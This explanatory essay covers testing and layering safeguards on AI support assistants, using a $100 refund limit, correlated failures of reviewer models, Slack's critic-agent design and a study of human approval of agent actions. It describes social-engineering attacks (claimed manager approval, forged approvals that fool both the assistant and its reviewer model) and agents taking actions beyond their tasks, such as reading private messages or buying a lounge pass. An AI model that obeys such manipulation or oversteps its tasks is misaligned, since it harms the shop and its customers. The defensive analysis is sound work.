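The result needs a confidence interval as well as a failure rate. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up). For 300 tests, the upper bound is about 1% with no failures, 1.6% with one and 2.6% with three.

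Passing every test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A control that fails on average once in 200 requests has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests (0.995³⁰⁰). Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. An agent needs a failure rate of about 0.01% per action for 99% of its 100-action runs to be free of breaches. Few developers can write 30,000 realistic and independent refund conversations.

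The bound applies only to the system and inputs the developer tested. If customers start pasting in messages that another AI system wrote for them, the test sample no longer represents the requests the system receives. A new model version has different weights and may do worse on a rule that the old one always followed, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with conflicting tool text. New documents change what the model reads. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats an update to the document collection as a significant change to the whole system that calls for new end-to-end tests, even when the model stays the same. After such changes, the old result is still a reason to expect similar behaviour, but it no longer supports the 95% figure.

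### A $100 refund limit

Suppose a shop's support assistant can issue refunds but must never give more than $100 on one order. The developer could write the rule in the system prompt, put the refund policy in the document collection, set a maximum of 100 in the schema for refund requests, or enforce a limit in the payment code. Each option lets some wrong refunds through.

| Wrong refund | Prompt rule | Retrieved policy | Schema maximum | Limit in payment code |
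|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 in one payment | Less likely | Less likely if the search finds the rule | Blocked | Blocked |
| Two payments of $80 on one order | Less likely | Less likely if the search finds the rule | Possible | Blocked if the code adds up earlier refunds |
| $80 for opened headphones, which the shop doesn't take back | Less likely only if the prompt mentions the exclusion | Less likely if the search finds the exclusion | Possible | Possible |
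| $80 for another customer's order | Possible | Possible | Possible | Blocked if the code checks who placed the order |

The prompt rule covers both ways of exceeding the limit, because the model can add two payments of $80 to get $160. But the rule works only if the model applies it every time, including when a customer insists that a manager has already agreed to $140. The retrieved policy has the same weakness, and the search may also miss the page or return last year's version with a limit of $150.

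The schema blocks the $140 payment if the decoder enforces numeric limits, but it checks each request separately, so it can't detect that an earlier request has used up the allowance. If the currency is in a separate field, a request for 100 pounds also passes, even though it is worth more than $100.

The payment code applies the same rules whatever is said in the conversation. It can look up earlier refunds, convert currencies and compare the order with the customer's account, but it can still go wrong. If two requests arrive at the same moment, the code may find no earlier refunds for either and pay both, unless the developer makes it process them one at a time. An assistant that can also issue gift cards could use them to get around the refund limit. These are ordinary software faults, which a programmer can find by reading the code and testing amounts such as $100.00, $100.01 and −$50.

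The payment limit doesn't prevent the $80 refund for opened headphones, because the amount is below the limit. The payment system may have no record that the customer opened them, so the decision depends on interpreting the customer's description. The prompt and the retrieved policy help with that interpretation. They reduce the number of mistaken refunds, while the limit in the code caps each one at $100.

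### Why two layers can fail together

A developer might instead add a second model call that reviews each refund before payment. If each layer wrongly allows a refund on 2% of requests, close to GPT 5.4's failure rate against conflicting users in IH-Benchmark, it is tempting to multiply and expect both to fail on only 0.04%. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails})$$

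and the last term can be far above 2% when both layers use the same model.

In a hypothetical case, 2% of requests contain a convincing forged approval. The assistant and the reviewer each fail on 80% of those requests and on 0.4% of the rest, so each fails on about 2% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.004 × 0.004, or about 1.3% of requests. This is about 32 times the 0.04% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. The reviewer therefore prevents only about a third of the assistant's failures.

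A reviewer helps more if it doesn't read the same misleading text, so the developer could give it only the order record and the proposed refund. Using a different company's model could also help, although models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses. The payment limit doesn't use the message as input, so the forgery has no effect on it.

In *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (December 2025), Dominic Marks of Slack describes a system that combines model reviews with ordinary code. Slack's security team had built an agent to investigate alerts, starting with a prompt of about 300 words. Some of its investigations were excellent, but in others it jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its assumptions and check several sources helped only partly, and Marks concludes that "prompts are just guidelines".

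The team then split the investigation into separate model calls, each with one task and a structured output, and used ordinary code to run them in order. The instruction to question the evidence became a separate task for a "critic" agent, which reads the experts' findings and the tool results behind them. In one case, an expert judged that a credential had been handled safely, but the critic spotted that the credential was exposed.

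The code guarantees that the critic runs, which a prompt couldn't, but the critic can still be wrong. Marks warns that structured outputs can contain hallucinations and that a call can fail if the format is too complicated for the model. The post reports more predictable behaviour but gives no failure rates, so it illustrates the design without measuring its reliability.

### What enforced limits cost

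A payment limit also blocks refunds that the shop owes. A customer who returns a faulty $140 coat within the deadline has to wait for staff to approve the refund. If the shop handles 2,000 valid refunds a month and 5% exceed $100, staff will have to approve 100 of them. Raising the limit to $150 reduces this work but increases how much each mistake can cost.

Many rules can't be written as code because they depend on meaning. No simple test can determine whether an output is courteous, gives medical advice or treats a complaint fairly. A developer can use a model to translate a broad rule into something that code can enforce, but the translation reintroduces uncertainty. Yan's tool-sorting model did this for rules such as "never delete anything". In a simulation, it missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Because the model was confident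 about most of its mistakes, sending the uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, and it raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

Asking a person to approve each risky action seems to solve both problems, because the code enforces the pause and the person supplies the judgement. In August 2026, Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

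One group had to approve or reject every action, and its members allowed 40.3% of the seven unnecessary ones. For a second group, a model approved the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unnecessary actions, but the participants allowed 46.1% of them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

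The third group had the most control in principle, but 60% of the unnecessary actions went ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. For private data, "never" would have blocked two unnecessary actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. But across the group, "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions.

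The third group's result was clearly worse than the first's, but its difference from the second group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. The participants had no money or data at stake, and people might be more careful with their own bank accounts. But the participants each made at most 18 decisions, and someone who sees dozens of requests every day may pay less attention to each.

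A shop could make approval more useful by sending staff only the refunds above the limit, along with the order record and the reason for each request. The shop would also have to check a sample of the approvals. Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt similarly in control, so people's confidence in an approval system is poor evidence that it stops the wrong actions.
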